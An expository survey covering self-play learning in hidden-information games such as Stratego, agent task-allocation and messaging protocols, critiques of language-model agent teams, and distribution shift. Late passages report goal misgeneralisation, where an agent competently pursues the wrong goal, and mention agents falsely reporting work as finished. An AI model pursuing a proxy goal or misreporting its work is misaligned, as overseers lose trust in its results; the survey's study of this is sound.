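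Researchers had good reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to fail at games with hidden information. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by playing a copy of itself may favour rock, then paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Researchers therefore spent about ten years adapting designed algorithms, including CFR, to neural networks.

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this had been necessary, in what is probably the most direct test of obsolescence in this part of the field. They compared four of these specialised methods with three general ones, called policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected and less likely when it leads to a worse one.

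| Method | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play: learn the best reply to the opponent's average past play |
| PSRO | Double oracle: learn the best reply to an equilibrium among earlier strategies |
| ESCHER | CFR |
| R-NaD | Equilibrium learning with a penalty that damps the cycles |
| PPO, PPG, MMD | General policy-gradient learning |

The five test games were a version of liar's dice and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, which is large enough for neural networks to be useful but small enough to compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method on every game, three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 training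 runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones. R-NaD and NFSP sometimes came close, PSRO was only occasionally competitive, and ESCHER never was. On phantom tic-tac-toe, the median exploitability across PSRO's settings was 0.99, where 1 means a perfect opponent always wins. MMD's exploitability was about 0.14 in a check run, roughly equivalent to a perfect opponent winning 57 games in 100 and losing the rest.

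Earlier researchers may have rated the general methods so poorly because they neglected one setting, the strength of an optional bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy. This bonus helps to damp the cycling. Its default strength in seven popular software libraries was between 0 and 0.01, but the best values in these games were between 0.05 and 0.2.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one method each from the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families, although researchers have developed dozens of variants, especially of PSRO. They also tuned the methods they expected to lose, and Samuel Sokota, one of the team, had helped to invent MMD. They published all the runs and the code so that others could try to do better.

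The experiment compares learning methods with each other, so it doesn't show that learning has replaced equilibrium computation. An appendix to the same paper shows that a designed algorithm is still far better for a game that fits in a computer's memory. After 512 passes through phantom tic-tac-toe, a version of CFR that stores every information set in a table reached an exploitability of 0.0004. On one version of dark Hex it reached 0.001, compared with about 0.20 for MMD. The experiment does make the specialised ways of attaching game-theoretic algorithms to neural networks look obsolete.

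Game theory also supplied the measure of success, and Rudolph and colleagues could not have ranked the methods properly without it. A contest between programs can mislead, because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. MMD also came out of research on equilibria. It chooses each new policy π to maximise

*E*[*q*] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π*ₜ*).

*E*[*q*] is the expected result. KL measures how much two policies differ, so the second term keeps the policy close to a fixed policy, ρ, which is often random play, and the third keeps it close to the current policy, π*ₜ*. The constants α and η set the strength of these two terms. General methods such as PPO already had rough equivalents of all three terms. The theory helped explain why these methods work and how strong their randomness bonus should be.

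### Stratego

Stratego is a much harder test, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and the opponent identifies them mostly by fighting them. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods used in poker have to track every hand a player might hold, and the equivalent is infeasible in Stratego. DeepMind's DeepNash was trained with R-NaD and used almost no search. It reached third place on the online platform Gravon, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players were still better.

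*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to outplay the best human Stratego players. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer received $100 for each win and could study the program's play between games, but the program did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

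Sokota and colleagues trained the program by policy-gradient self-play, starting with strong randomisation and large updates and reducing both over time. When they reduced the randomisation too quickly, the program improved fast and then got stuck with predictable play that was often easy to exploit.

The program uses a new, simple search. Before each move, a second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays each candidate move forward from these predictions for up to 40 moves and estimates the results. It then makes one more training update, for this decision only, and picks a move from the improved policy. The search took about 1.3 seconds per move. It avoids the poker programs' problem because it samples the hidden arrangements instead of listing them all.

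Nobody has calculated the exploitability of Ataraxos, because Stratego is far too large for the calculation. A perfect opponent might beat it easily, and 60 games against people can't rule that out. The match is better evidence than a normal tournament because Niemeijer had a chance to look for weaknesses, but the 2007 poker program had a measured limit on how much it could lose within its simplified game.

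The same broad approach has worked elsewhere. Straka, Lisý and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play for an online war game in which much of the map is hidden. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. But new search algorithms are still producing results too. Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026) presented one that reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

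### Language models in strategic games

Each of these programs was trained on one game, whereas a language model can attempt any game that someone explains to it. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys the early tests. GTBench covers ten board, card, negotiation and auction games, and GameBench covers nine varied games. On GameBench, GPT-4 could not match people at zero-sum games. That result dates from 2024, so it is poor evidence about current models.

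More recent research trains language models by self-play. In SPIRAL, two language-model agents play text-based zero-sum games against each other while training continually updates the model. Hao and colleagues report that this improved the model's general problem solving as well as its play. MARSHAL, which mixes cooperative and competitive games, had similar benefits. The games are partly a way to train general reasoning. A model that reasons better afterwards may still be easy to exploit in any one of them, and a win rate against a fixed set of opponents can't rule that out.

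For a small game, a language model that can run code can also write a regret-matching program and play the strategy it returns. The user then gets the worst-case guarantee, provided the model has described the game correctly. Neller and Lanctot's version for rock-paper-scissors is only a page or two long. Language models can help invent new game-solving algorithms too.

Negotiation is harder for a solver to handle. Meta's CICERO (2022) played Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which people make and break alliances in conversation. It used a language model to write messages and a separate planning program to choose its moves and predict the other players' moves. Hao and colleagues describe LLM-Nash, a theory that treats an agent's choice of reasoning prompt as its strategy. The resulting equilibria can differ from those of the underlying game, because an agent limited to certain ways of reasoning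 may never consider its best move.

### If learning is the answer, what is the question?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers were pursuing several different aims without separating them. They distinguished five:

- to compute equilibria, using learning as the method of calculation;
- to describe how people and other natural agents learn when others are learning too;
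- to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, so that nobody would gain by switching to a different rule;
- to design agents that learn to cooperate on a shared goal;
- to design an agent that earns as much as possible among others with their own goals.

Peter Stone (2007), an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that game theory was too narrow a frame. He saw the large open question as how, and perhaps whether, agents could usefully learn together in complex domains.

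Eleven years later, in *Is multiagent deep reinforcement learning the answer or the question?*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) pointed to successes in Go, poker and team video games. They also explained that learning is harder with several agents because each one's best behaviour keeps changing as the others learn. Their laboratory, RBC Borealis, added in a summary of the survey that plain self-play did not give the best results. The Stratego and Generals.io programs have since weakened that conclusion for two-player games.

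Learning has clearly succeeded at calculating good strategies for two-player zero-sum games. CFR did this using a table, with a proof of convergence, and policy-gradient methods do it approximately for games too big for a table. These results also answer much of Stone's question about complex domains, as long as the domain has a fast simulator and a clear winner.

Ataraxos learned by playing itself and had stopped learning before it met Niemeijer, so only Niemeijer learned from an opponent during the match. A program could win more by exploiting a weak player's habits, but it would have to leave its safe strategy, and a stronger player pretending to be weak might then exploit it. Neller and Lanctot listed part of this as an open problem in 2013: how to choose, among several equilibrium strategies, the one that gains most from an opponent's mistakes.

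Matches between programs and champions also reveal little about how people learn, or about which learning rules would be in equilibrium with each other. When agents' interests only partly conflict, self-play can train one pair always to go to the film and another pair always to go to the football. Each pair does well by itself, but an agent from one pair will fail to coordinate with a partner from the other. A low exploitability score in a zero-sum game doesn't measure this problem.

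## Dividing work and exchanging messages among agents

Agents that work with unfamiliar agents can't rely on habits from their own training. They need a way to agree on who does which job, and messages that both sides understand the same way. Multiagent researchers began designing protocols for this around 1980, but most people who build teams of language-model agents now use plain English instead.

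### The Contract Net

Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol of 1980 gives out jobs much as a homeowner finds a builder, by asking for quotes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its steps as they apply to today's agents. Say a dispatcher program has a parcel for room 214 and can reach three delivery robots:

1. The dispatcher announces the job to all three, with the requirements (a 4 kg parcel from the mail room), the basis for choosing (earliest delivery) and a deadline for bids, perhaps ten seconds.
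2. Each robot compares the job with its own situation. Robot A is halfway through another delivery and bids nine minutes. Robot B is free and bids five. Robot C has a low battery and doesn't bid.
3. The dispatcher awards the job to B.
4. B delivers the parcel and reports back. If B gets stuck, it reports that, and the dispatcher can announce the job again.

The dispatcher doesn't need the robots' locations or workloads, because each robot works out its bid from information that only it has. B could also announce part of the job and so become another robot's manager.

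The protocol is less good at dividing up several jobs. Suppose robot A would need 2 minutes for parcel 1 and 3 for parcel 2, robot B would need 3 and 10, and each can take only one parcel. If the dispatcher announces parcel 1 first, A wins it, B is left with parcel 2, and the total is 12 minutes. If it announces parcel 2 first, A wins that instead, B takes parcel 1, and the total is 6. A central program that had all four times would find the better division immediately.

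Bidders also have to report their costs honestly. If different companies own the robots, each may bid more than the job would cost it. The standard remedy in economics is to give the job to the lowest bidder but pay the second-lowest bid. A company whose cost is £3 and whose only rival bids £5 then receives £5 whether it bids £3 or £4.90, so it has nothing to gain by exaggerating. This is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the set of auction rules that Wooldridge gave as an example of agent research in wide use.

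### Messages with defined meanings

The Contract Net specifies the order of messages but not the language they are written in. Around 1990 the US defence research agency ARPA launched the Knowledge Sharing Effort to help programs exchange knowledge. According to Botti, its researchers concluded that agents need three levels of language: a syntax for writing facts, a shared vocabulary (an "ontology") that defines the terms, and a language for stating what the sender is doing with the facts, such as asking or asserting.

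KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, supplied the last of these. A dispatcher that wants to know whether a corridor is open might send:

```
(ask-if
  :sender      dispatcher
  :receiver    robot_2
  :reply-with  q17
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    building_map
  :content     "passable(corridor_1)")
```

The first word is the performative, which gives the purpose of the message. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who pointed out that people use words to do things, such as promising or ordering, as well as to describe. Robot 2 can recognise a yes-or-no question before it looks at the content. Its reply, a `tell` message, will carry the label q17 so that the dispatcher can match it to the question. KQML does not prescribe a language for the content. As *CoordX Types* (2026) explains, KQML also relies on "facilitators", agents that keep a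 register of services and forward messages to agents that can handle them.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced a stricter successor with 22 message types. FIPA defined each type by the sender's state of mind, so an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it. This works when an agent's beliefs are a list that somebody can inspect, as in a BDI agent. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) objects that this approach doesn't suit independently built agents, whose internals are hidden. A receiver can't check what the sender believes, and with a language model it's unclear what checking would involve.

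Some researchers therefore defined messages by public commitments instead. If B accepts a delivery, it is committed to delivering the parcel, whatever its internal state, and anyone with the message log can tell whether it kept the commitment. *G2CP* (2026) credits Fornara and Colombetti with formalising this approach. It also reports that, in practice, agents with different vocabularies often failed to understand each other despite the standards.

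### Orchestrators and plain text

A typical language-model team has an orchestrator, a model that splits the user's request into subtasks, writes instructions for each in English and combines the answers. For a question about a merger, it might assign one agent to read the news and regulatory announcements, another to read the companies' official filings, and a third to estimate the effect on operations. The agents are usually separate calls to a language model, each with its own instructions, tools and context.

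The orchestrator allocates tasks, as the Contract Net does, but the agents don't bid for them. It picks an agent based on a short description of what the agent can do, so it may send a question about filings to an agent that doesn't have them. Some of the "agents" are also just one-off requests to a model with a fixed role. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls these modules and reserves the word "agent" for something that keeps a private memory from one turn to the next. By that definition, many of these teams have one agent and several modules, which is close to Dietterich's complaint that they are ordinary computer programs.

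English has advantages as a message language. Bădică and colleagues note that it can express nuance and context that no formal agent language can encode, although programs could process short formal messages very quickly. The receiver doesn't need a special parser, and the sender can mention things that a formal standard doesn't cover.

Two newer standards settle some of the practical details. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an agent connects to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, specifies how one agent hands a task to another. Neither defines what the words in a message mean. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a message that asks for `book_flight` with the destination "New York". The format can be valid while the two agents disagree about which airports count, or whether booking includes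 paying. FIPA messages had a field for naming the vocabulary, but no procedure for agents whose vocabularies differed. A language model can at least guess the meaning or ask, which earlier agents mostly couldn't.

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, ran the same model with both the MCP and A2A standards. MCP was faster for simple queries, while A2A was cheaper and did better on complicated comparisons of several projects. But the MCP version was a single agent with tools and the A2A version was a team of agents, so this pilot study compares ways of organising the work more than message formats.

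The old protocols can run on top of the new standards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes code that sends a Contract Net announcement as structured data from one language-model agent to others. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes auction and bargaining rules as an official extension to A2A. In its sealed-bid auction, no agent except the auctioneer may receive a bid before bidding closes. The software can enforce that rule, whereas an English instruction not to look at other bids works only if the model follows it.

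### Four objections

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic criticism of language-model teams. It is a position paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and its co-authors include Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck. Besides the familiar complaint about uncited work, it raises objections about social behaviour, environments, coordination and communication, and emergence.

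On social behaviour, La Malfa and colleagues object that developers train language models one at a time to answer users rather than to deal with each other. An agent in the full sense should be able to reason about other agents' goals, negotiate with them and enlist their help. In most language-model teams, all the cooperation comes from the orchestrator or the prompts, and some "teams" are just several models voting on an answer. They would like developers to include cooperation and competition in training.

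Part of the evidence for this is out of date. They cite tests, mostly from 2023, in which models failed to work out what someone else believed or wanted, though they acknowledge that other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. The models in those tests came before the reasoning models that greatly changed the results on planning.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tests something similar. Several agents on a map each choose a goal without discussing it, and when two choose the same one, each has to decide whether to give way. With the best possible assignment of goals, the last agent finishes after 13.17 steps on average, compared with 16.11 under a simple greedy rule. Teams using two versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 took 13.74 and 13.78 steps, closing about four-fifths of the gap. Teams using two older Llama models did worse than the greedy rule.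 Anticipating others on a small map is a narrow skill, but the result contradicts any general claim that language models can't anticipate other agents.

La Malfa and colleagues reviewed about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation from 2023 to 2025. Most used deterministic environments that ran in discrete steps and were only partly visible to the agents, and the great majority represented everything as text. Text-only environments suit language models but exclude most other agents. Even for language models, a long description of the world can overflow the context. In CAMEL, an early framework, pairs of models accidentally swapped roles, repeated instructions or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly.

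They add that an environment containing language models can't be fully deterministic, because the models behave unpredictably. This argument is weaker, because an environment is usually called deterministic if the agents' actions settle what happens next, however the agents choose those actions. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has deterministic rules even though the best strategy is random. They are right that the unpredictability matters for safety, since a model may not follow an emergency procedure every time.

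La Malfa and colleagues make a stronger argument about coordination. Real agents work at their own pace, so one may receive a new batch of data before it has dealt with the last. Computer scientists solved this decades ago, for instance by storing the new batch in a queue or telling the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed language-model agents working asynchronously, while one public list of papers on teams of such agents has more than 1,400 entries. In most teams, the agents took turns, or worked in parallel and then waited for all of them to finish.

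They also argue that English uses many tokens and is ambiguous. "A car is coming" might be information or a warning, whereas a performative specifies which is meant. They would keep English for first contact and for errors, and use structured messages for everything routine. (They use Austin's term "illocutionary" loosely, applying it only to informing, though warning and requesting are also illocutionary acts in his theory.) They mention methods that cut the tokens in a team's messages, in one case by 28–73%, but these need extensive tuning that doesn't carry over to new tasks.

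Their last objection concerns emergence, which means behaviour that a whole system shows but its individual parts don't. Researchers have left language-model agents to interact in a simulated town and in the game Minecraft, and reported that the agents spread news or developed the beginnings of a civilisation. La Malfa and colleagues looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few defined a way to measure it, while most described the most interesting episodes. Without a measure, a reader can't tell whether the agents coordinated or whether each did what a capable model would have done by itself. Description is a reasonable start, as it was for biologists watching ants and birds, but it can't show that one system coordinates better than another.

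### What goes wrong in teams

La Malfa and colleagues rely partly on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues studied traces, the full records of what a team's agents wrote and did. Cemri and colleagues developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces, then published more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven popular frameworks. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces to test whether the labels could be applied consistently. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but 15 traces is a small sample.

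The failures fall into three categories: poorly specified tasks or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. La Malfa and colleagues, using an earlier version of the study, attribute 37% of the failures to misalignment and coordination. Better message exchange might therefore address a large minority of the failures, but it would do little for a team whose instructions were wrong from the start or one that never tested its answer.

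A share like this also doesn't show how many failed tasks would succeed if coordination were fixed. Agents that stop misunderstanding each other's messages may still fail because the problem is too hard for the model. Measuring the effect of coordination requires an experiment that changes only coordination.

### When extra agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks) and gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same prompts and about the same total computing. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, a hybrid of the two, and agents that worked independently. The table gives average success rates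 for three of these five arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

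Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3%, but this average doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a team for a particular task. Teams did better at financial analysis because agents could study news, filings and operations separately and then combine their findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft involves looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, and each step depends on the one before. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, and used up its budget on messages about work that a single agent did with little extra effort.

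Kim and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own averages include an exception, since teams of debating equals raised the score on office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%. They call the levelling-off of gains their most robust finding, but the statistics are less clear. The term for diminishing returns from more agents does not pass their strictest test. The effect of the single agent's score by itself does pass, but it mainly shows that tasks one agent finds easy are also easy for a team.

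Errors spread differently depending on who checks the work. An orchestrator can compare the agents' answers and reject one that contradicts the others, and debating agents can challenge each other. The independent agents had no such check, because the program that collected their answers joined them together without taking a vote. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure is an estimate, taken from the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since single agents already failed more than half of them on average. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

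More communication can also create mistakes. Hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents, used about six times as many tokens as a single agent. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only an orchestrator.

The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, and no team had more than nine agents. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each added agent left fewer for the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent can do too little reasoning, but this applies only when the budget is fixed.

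### Learned coordination and very large teams

Engineers designed all the team structures in that study. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to run what it calls an agent swarm. The orchestrator learns when to create helpers and what work to give them, but training does not change the helpers. An orchestrator can easily end up doing everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it early in training for working in parallel, and later mainly for finishing the task. This partly answers the complaint that developers train models only in isolation. It also fits the results of Kim and colleagues, because a trained orchestrator can learn not to divide a three-step task.

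The largest success so far is in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for one agent. The result shows that language-model teams can grow well beyond a handful of members without being overwhelmed by their own messages. Who deserves credit for the method is in dispute.

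It's harder to tell how much the coordination contributed. Searching for a proof suits a large team unusually well, because agents can try many ideas at once and a computer can check the result, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. To separate the effect of coordination from that of sheer effort, OpenAI would have to give the same budget to 10,000 agents that never communicate.

Smaller experiments suggest that the difference could go in either direction. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) describes agents that could use a shared message board while they investigated unknown functions. In most runs with Anthropic's Fable, each agent looked at the empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. When agents had eight queries for each function, a team using OpenAI's Astra first shared results after seven,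 too late to plan much of the search together. These are some of the strongest models available, and the agents often used messages more to report results than to coordinate.

### Would the old protocols have helped?

No published experiment seems to have compared two language-model teams that do the same jobs and differ only in whether they use the Contract Net, though several studies come close.

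Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, revived the blackboard, another design from around 1980. Their system had to answer questions using a large, disorganised collection of data files. They divided the files among helper agents, each of which studied its share beforehand. The main agent then posted requests on a shared board without addressing them to any particular helper, and any helper that thought it had something relevant replied. These requests and replies resemble the announcements and bids of the Contract Net, but there was no award step because the main agent received all the replies and decided which to use.

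On each of three benchmarks, the blackboard solved 13% to 57% more problems than the best alternative, and the alternatives included a team whose orchestrator assigned the work. The orchestrator had to guess which helper held the right files, while each helper could check its own. The requests were in ordinary English, which weakens Kim and colleagues' remark that blackboards are of limited use to language models because they assume structured messages. In this case, the useful part of the old design was letting the helpers decide which requests to take, rather than the formal language.

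Bidding is harder to transfer. A robot can calculate its travel time, but a language model that gives itself a 90% chance of success may be badly wrong. *COALESCE* (2025) similarly argues that language models' skills are hard to quantify and their results uncertain, which complicates both bidding and judging whether a contractor has fulfilled the contract. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) addresses this by auctioning each step of a problem among models and tools, and adjusting the bidders' stated confidence for how well it matches their competence. An unmodified Contract Net would presumably have favoured the most overconfident model. *Agora*'s method beat or roughly matched the alternatives on five benchmarks.

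The most direct measurement comes from a robot simulation in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026). Drones had to find people in a city with a spreading fire, and ground robots had to escort them to safety. A language model chose which drones to hand over to a conventional coverage program, which kept them moving and sent them to important areas more often. The model also wrote tasks for the ground robots, and an optimisation program assigned the tasks.

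When the researchers removed the coverage program and had the language model also plan the drones' routes, the share of people rescued fell from 98.1% to 93.1%. Calls to the model rose from about 32 to 62 per run, and token use roughly doubled. However, each of the five runs had only about 35 people to rescue, so the difference is fewer than two people per run. Average rescue times were shorter without the coverage program, at 82 steps compared with 102, but that average leaves out anyone the robots never rescued, so a team that misses the people who are hardest to find can look faster. The evidence that the coverage program reduces calls and tokens is more convincing than the evidence that it improves rescues.

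The choice of protocol may matter as much as the choice of model. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compares four ways of organising the same agents. The best, in which agents worked one after another and could read their predecessors' finished work, scored 44% higher than the worst, in which they relied on a shared history. This method also beat a central coordinator with all three of the stronger models in a follow-up test, though another language model judged the quality. The title is a call to let agents organise themselves, but the best method still fixes the order in which they work, which is a small piece of protocol.

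Old ideas might also help with some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued. If agents labelled their questions and replies, as in KQML, it would be easy to detect when one had ignored a question. A record of commitments would show when an agent had accepted a job and never finished it. But a model can put a made-up figure in a valid `tell` message, and a contractor can report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. To catch those failures, someone has to check the work itself.

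Protocols probably matter most between agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent has private information and answers to a different owner, some of the failures they listed disappear, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, but new ones arise. For example, an agent may harm its owner's interests by revealing the highest price the owner would accept. KQML and FIPA were meant for agents from different makers, but *CoordX Types* notes that neither the original KQML paper nor FIPA's message structure specification defines how a receiver can verify who sent a message. Two companies would need such verification before letting their agents sign a contract.

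## How learned systems behave outside their training data

Researchers tested nearly all the learned policies described so far on cases that were not in the training data, but in most of those tests the new cases came from the same source as the training cases. For example, a pathfinding policy trained on millions of mazes is given another maze. Learned systems usually generalise well to such cases. The results of a large test can be trusted if the cases in use also come from the same source, because the failure rates in testing and in use will then be close.

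That reasoning fails when a system is used on new kinds of cases. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Gini's warning about generalising, in the collection by Endriss and colleagues, applies mainly to such shifts.

### How a perfect test record can mislead

Suppose a delivery robot's policy always fails on a wet floor, where the robot skids past its turning and gets stuck. In the building where engineers test it, the cleaners mop at night, so only one delivery in 10,000 crosses a wet floor. The engineers run 3,000 test deliveries. The chance that they see no failure at all is

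(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The policy's true failure rate in this building is 0.01%, so a test of 3,000 deliveries has about a three in four chance of recording no failures. A clean run would support the correct conclusion that the failure rate in this building is probably below 0.1%, because a policy that failed more than once in 1,000 deliveries would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

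The company then installs the robot in a hospital where the cleaners work during the day, and one delivery in ten crosses a wet floor. With the same policy, the robot now fails 10% of the time, a thousand times as often as before.

Running more tests in the first building is a slow way to find the fault. The engineers would need about 30,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They could expose it in a minute by pouring water on the floor, but someone would first have to think of testing the robot on wet floors.

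### A bound on the error

Computer scientists have worked out how much worse a learned system can get when its surroundings change. The standard result is from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It covers systems that make yes-or-no decisions:

error in use ≤ error in testing + *D* + λ.

Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree at some rate in testing and at some rate in use. *D* is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. λ is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single such rule could achieve.

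Suppose each delivery depends on one decision, whether to slow down before the turning. A second rule differs from the robot's only on wet floors. The two rules disagree in 0.0001 of the test deliveries and 0.1 of the hospital deliveries, so *D* is at least 0.0999. If some rule would work perfectly in both buildings, λ is zero and the bound is at least 0.0001 + 0.0999 = 0.1. The robot's actual failure rate in the hospital is also 0.1, so the bound can be exact in this example.

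People can rarely calculate the bound. To estimate *D*, the engineers need recordings from the hospital before they install the robot there. A large network can also represent many different rules, including pairs that agree on everything in the first building and disagree on most things in the second. *D* is then close to 1, which makes the bound unhelpful because it reaches 100%.

λ is harder still, because it depends on the correct decisions in the new place. Imagine that a red light over a door means "wait" in the first building and "go through quickly" in the hospital. No rule based on the light can work in both, so λ is large. Recordings of the hospital's doors would show plenty of red lights, but they wouldn't reveal that the meaning had changed.

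### Several models that fit equally well

One reason learned systems fail outside their training data is that several rules often fit that data equally well. Suppose a program learns to predict how long a robot takes to travel along a corridor, and every corridor in the training data has exactly one door for every ten metres. "Six seconds per ten metres", "six seconds per door" and any weighted average of the two all fit the data perfectly. For a new 60-metre corridor with no doors, the first rule predicts 36 seconds and the second predicts zero. More data from the original corridors can't show which rule is right, because both predict the same times there.

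In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same type of network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance differed noticeably on blurred or otherwise degraded ones. Networks that screened photographs of the retina for disease also performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

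An engineer who picks the network with the best ordinary test score therefore leaves its behaviour on new cameras partly to chance. The remedy is to test several networks on the changes likely to matter and choose among them by the results. This works for changes someone can name in advance, as with the bucket of water.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with its intended goal during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives the standard demonstration. It uses Procgen, a collection of video games that generate a new level each time, which other researchers had designed to make agents generalise. In one game, a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere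 else, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level.

The agent still handled the obstacles skilfully. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of failure. In capability misgeneralisation, a policy acts incompetently in new situations, like the robot on the wet floor. In goal misgeneralisation, it acts competently towards the wrong goal. Engineers should treat the two differently, because planning with a better model of its surroundings helps an agent avoid clumsy mistakes but also helps it reach a wrong goal more reliably.

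Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training could reduce the problem, since placing the coin elsewhere in some levels rewards the agent for telling the coin from the end of the level. But if such levels are very rare, they hardly affect the agent's average score. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 10,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01% of the available reward.

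*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst regret on any level, where regret is the gap between its score and the best possible score. This makes the rare level matter as much as any other, because an agent that ignores the coin there has the largest regret possible. The paper proves that an agent with close to the best average score can still have the wrong goal, but that this can't happen if its worst-case regret is close to the smallest possible. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The method can only use levels that the generator can produce, so changing the objective won't help if the generator never moves the coin.

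### Taxi routes with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied distribution shift using taxi directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to continue lists of directions such as "N, NW, E", given a starting point and a destination. One model learned from shortest routes, and another from shortest routes varied slightly, as if traffic had slowed some streets. A third learned from random routes.

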